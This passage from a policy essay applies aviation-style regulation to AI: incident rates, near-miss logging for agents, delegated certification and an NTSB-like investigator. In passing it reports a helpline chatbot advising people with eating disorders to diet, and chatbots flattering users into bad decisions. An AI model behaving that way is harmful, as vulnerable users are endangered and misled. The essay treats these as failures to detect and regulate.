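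*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) mentions a real case that would probably fit, in which a helpline's chatbot advised people with eating disorders to diet. The advice might be harmless to many other people, but it was dangerous here because of who was likely to ask and how they were likely to respond.

Such failures are harder to count than to define. Sidhu and colleagues ask how to count harm that one model causes across many people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and one in a million leads to a serious mistake. That is 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year, too many to investigate the way the NTSB investigates a crash. If an update doubled the rate, each new failure would look much like the old ones. It therefore makes sense to require individual reports for the gravest cases, and a report on the rest whenever tests or samples show that a rate has risen sharply.

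Calculating an incident rate also requires a measure of use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw counts cannot distinguish a more harmful system from a more widely used one. Airline accident rates are based on the number of flights, and AI providers would likewise have to report how much their systems are used as well as the number of incidents.

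Finding the failures may be the biggest obstacle. Pilots who descend too early usually find out, but someone who makes a bad decision after a chatbot flatters them may never realize that the flattery influenced it. Automated monitoring helps only in part. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, and those were technical failures, which are easier to spot than harm from flattery. Searching conversations for signs of harm also means reading what people thought was private.

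Agents are more promising because their actions leave records. If a user approves an action and reverses it a minute later, the software can log a possible near miss without access to the user's private thoughts. Many of these reversals will only mean that the user changed their mind, but a sudden rise after an update would be worth investigating. A reporting system only accumulates records unless organisations act on them, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that they should turn near misses into new tests, interface changes and guidance for operators.

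### Expertise and delegated certification

Regulators need people who can understand these reports and judge a manufacturer's evidence. Corrigan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the FAA already had the legal power to regulate AI in aircraft, but did not appear to employ the experts it would need. The FAA's software checks assumed "repeatable and deterministic results", which are hard to get from machine learning, and did not cover the quality of training data.

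The FAA has often dealt with such shortages by delegating certification work, much of it to the manufacturers' own employees. A manufacturer's engineers know the design better than any inspector, and the FAA could not check every part of an airliner itself. But the manufacturer still pays the engineers who act for the regulator. Corrigan and colleagues report that watchdogs had warned for years about poor supervision of these certifiers, and that others have linked such lapses to recent safety incidents involving Boeing aircraft.

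After the 737 MAX accidents, Congress kept delegation but limited it. The FAA may no longer delegate a finding that an airliner's critical design features comply with the rules until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human factors. This limit seems right, because an engineer employed by the manufacturer may be able to check a wiring diagram fairly but has far more room for wishful thinking when estimating how quickly pilots will respond.

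The EU AI Act delegates more than aviation regulation does. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and benefits, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body. A European regulator could adopt the American limit on delegation by reviewing the provider's assumptions about the people who oversee the system and leaving the rest of the assessment to the provider.

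The expertise needed for that review might also be less scarce than people suppose. To judge whether case workers catch planted errors, a regulator needs someone who can design a fair experiment, and that person doesn't have to be able to explain the inside of a neural network. Aviation, nuclear and medical regulators have employed such people for decades. The regulator would still need AI specialists to say which errors to plant.

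### Sector regulators or one AI body

Corrigan and colleagues would start with the agencies that already exist. These agencies have legal powers over aircraft, medicines and banks regardless of the technology involved, so they can act without waiting for a new law. They also know their industries, and teaching aviation experts about AI is probably easier than teaching AI experts about aviation, medicine and every other industry. This knowledge is especially important for interaction failures, because the same confidence display could help a radiologist who has ten minutes but distract a pilot who has ten seconds.

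The strongest objection to this plan is that general-purpose AI crosses the boundaries between agencies. Corrigan and colleagues concede that some chatbots may not fit under any of them. An agent that books flights, sorts medical bills and moves money would fall under several, and each would see only the failures in its own area. Existing agencies can also be slow. When the White House asked them in 2019 to review their powers over AI, the health department was one of the few to respond. Agencies may grow too close to the companies they regulate, a criticism the FAA has faced for years.

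Supporters of a cross-sector body argue that a general-purpose technology needs a regulator with equally broad responsibilities. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. A cross-sector body could pool scarce specialists, notice when one model causes similar mistakes in hospitals and offices, and set common methods for testing approval requests or flattery.

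A central agency's main weakness would be its distance from the work. It could establish that a model gives wrong answers 2% of the time, but whether a nurse on a night shift will catch them depends on the ward. Corrigan and colleagues add that a new agency would take years to fund and staff. A single regulator would also give lobbyists one place to focus, and any bad rule it adopted would apply to every sector.

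Transport already combines the two approaches. The FAA regulates aircraft and NHTSA regulates cars, while the NTSB investigates accidents involving both, as well as trains, ships and pipelines. NTSB investigators could study BlueCruise with methods they had used for cockpits because drivers and pilots lose track of automation in similar ways. An AI equivalent of the NTSB could leave product rules to the agencies that know each field and investigate failures in any field, including those involving chatbots that no agency covers. Someone else would still have to write the rules for those chatbots, since an investigator can only recommend them.

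An investigator of AI failures would need the power to obtain logs, past model versions and companies' own test results. The NTSB could reconstruct the BlueCruise crashes because the cars had recorded where the drivers were looking. After a failure involving a chatbot, the provider may already have replaced the model and deleted the conversation, so a rule on what providers must keep, and for how long, would have to come first.
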